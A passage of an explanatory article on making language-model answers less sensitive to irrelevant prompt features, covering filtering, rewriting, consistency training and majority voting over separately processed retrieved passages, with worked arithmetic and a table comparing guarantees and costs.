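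Usually the program can't know in advance what is relevant, so it asks a model to decide. That model can make mistakes, and its decisions may themselves depend on irrelevant features. Suppose the main model is right 90% of the time with a clean prompt, 80% with the unrelated text and 20% when the filter has deleted something it needed. If the filter removes all the unrelated text but also deletes necessary text in 5% of cases, accuracy is

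$$0.95\times 90\% + 0.05\times 20\% = 86.5\%$$

At an error rate of 15%, accuracy falls to 79.5%, slightly worse than with no filter. The break-even point is one case in seven.

Average accuracy can hide this harm, because the filter may help most users while always deleting the same kind of important detail. For example, a patient's age may look irrelevant to a medical question but matter if the answer involves a drug that children can't take. A safer filter keeps any text that might be relevant, but it also leaves more irrelevant text. Filtering also seems unlikely to eliminate the instability that Zhang and colleagues found, because a filter may miss some irrelevant text, and even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect on GPT-5.4.

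Rewriting the prompt in plain, standard wording could also remove typing errors and odd phrasing, but it may change the prompt's meaning. When Tahmasebi and Weber had a model reword descriptions of graphs, it preserved the graph in 88% of cases when the graph had 12 points, but in only 67% when it had 24. They could check this automatically because they knew the correct graph. For a long email or a medical history, checking the rewritten version could take as much work as answering the question.

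### Training for consistency

A developer can train the model itself to give the same answer to equivalent prompts. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two versions of one question and $y^*$ the correct answer. One possible loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L = -\log p(y^*\mid x) + \lambda \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x')}$$

The first term penalises a low probability for the correct answer. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two versions produce the same probabilities and grows as they differ. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. If the model assigns 70% to 6 m/s and 30% to 8 m/s in one order, but 50% to each in another, the divergence is about 0.08.

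The first term is essential because a model that gave the same answer to every question would have no divergence. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found a milder form of this problem when models tried to reconstruct scrambled text. Uncertain models often gave the same generic explanation for every order, which made them seem more reliable than they were.

The loss also requires truly equivalent prompts. If the developer shuffles the steps of a recipe and penalises the model for changing its answer, she trains it to ignore the order of the steps even though the order matters.

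Training on varied examples can work well on a narrow task. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a very small model to count links in graphs written in one standard form. It was 100% accurate on that form but only 85% accurate on random rewritings. A second copy, trained on random rewritings without a separate penalty for inconsistency, gave the same answer however a graph was written.

*Towards Order Fairness* (2026) proposes training larger models to keep their answer probabilities the same whatever the order of retrieved documents or worked examples. In its tests of Llama-3.2-3B with eight random orders, a very large share of questions were sensitive to order before this training.

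Cheng and colleagues combined training with shared positions. The shared-position design made answers more consistent in all 24 combinations of model and test, but it lowered average accuracy in 18. To recover the lost accuracy, they trained each modified model to reproduce the probabilities the original model gave in the original order. Averaged over the tests, the share of questions answered correctly in every order was 1.95 to 4.20 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The consistency came mainly from the design, since the training never compared two orders directly.

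It is less clear whether a model trained to ignore one irrelevant feature also ignores others. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned models on one test and tried them on three others, and Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases. This shows that its accuracy carries over to new questions, but the irrelevant feature was still the order of the options. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues tested whether training on order also protects against unrelated text or typing errors.

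Training a model to ignore some kinds of irrelevant context may not teach it to ignore others, since even the type and length of irrelevant text changed which questions were affected in tests by Zhang and colleagues. A developer could check this by training a model on shuffled options and unrelated webpages, then measuring how often typing errors, which it never saw in training, change its answers.

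### Voting over isolated passages

When an answer draws on passages from several documents, a program can limit the influence of each passage by asking the model the question separately with each one and then taking a vote among the answers. An irrelevant passage can then change only one vote, and the order of the passages has no effect.

Suppose a search returns ten pages about when a bridge opened. Seven lead the model to answer 1932, two lead it to answer 1930, and one gives no answer. Changing one page can move one vote from 1932 to 1930, which narrows the lead by two.

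| Pages changed | Votes for 1932 | Votes for 1930 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1932 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1932 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1932 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1930 |

The result therefore can't change if anyone alters at most two pages, whatever they write. In general, if the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the next has $n_2$, the result is safe against $m$ changed passages whenever

$$2m < n_1 - n_2$$

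Adding a page is less harmful than changing one, because it adds at most one vote to the other side. Four extra pages would not overturn the result, since they could at worst make the vote seven to six. But if the search always returns exactly ten pages, a new page replaces an old one and counts as a changed page.

The bound is a certificate for one particular answer, and the program can calculate it without any information about how the model works. The calculation assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same question and passage. If server load can change some of the votes, those also count towards $m$.

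A certified answer may still be wrong. If seven pages copied the same mistake from one source, the mistake would win the vote and be certified. The bound is also useless when only one passage contains the answer, as with the lawyer's single letter about the notice period, because changing that letter can change the result.

Isolating passages fails when the answer requires combining two of them. If one letter gives the date a contract began and another says it lasts three years, neither alone shows when the contract ends. The program could ask about pairs of letters instead, but each of 20 letters appears in 19 pairs, so changing one letter could change 19 of the 190 votes.

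### Guarantees and costs

The costs below are relative to one ordinary call.

| Method | Guarantee | Extra cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over all orders | Exact for the order of the chosen items | 24 calls for four options | Irrelevant text, wording and layout |
| Averaging over rotations | Exact for rotations only | 4 calls for four options | Other orders |
| Averaging over random orders | Approximate, improving with more orders | One call per order | Some order dependence |
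| Sorting or a fixed template | Exact for the features it standardises | Almost none | Wording and anything the template leaves unchanged |
| PINE | Exact for the order of marked items, apart from rounding | About 2 times as long for two answers, 8 times for 20 documents | Content of irrelevant items |
| Set-LLM | Exact for the order of marked items, apart from rounding | Fine-tuning and 32-bit calculation | Content of irrelevant items |
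| Position-bias correction | None, unless the bias is constant and additive | Calls to measure the bias | Preferences that vary by question or task |
| Filtering or rewriting | None, unless equivalent prompts become identical | Usually one extra call | Text the filter misses and errors it introduces |
| Consistency training | None | Training on several versions of each prompt | Features absent from training, and some flips on those included |
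| Voting over isolated passages | The result survives $m$ changed passages if $2m < n_1 - n_2$ | One short call per passage | Wording of the question, and passages when the vote is close |
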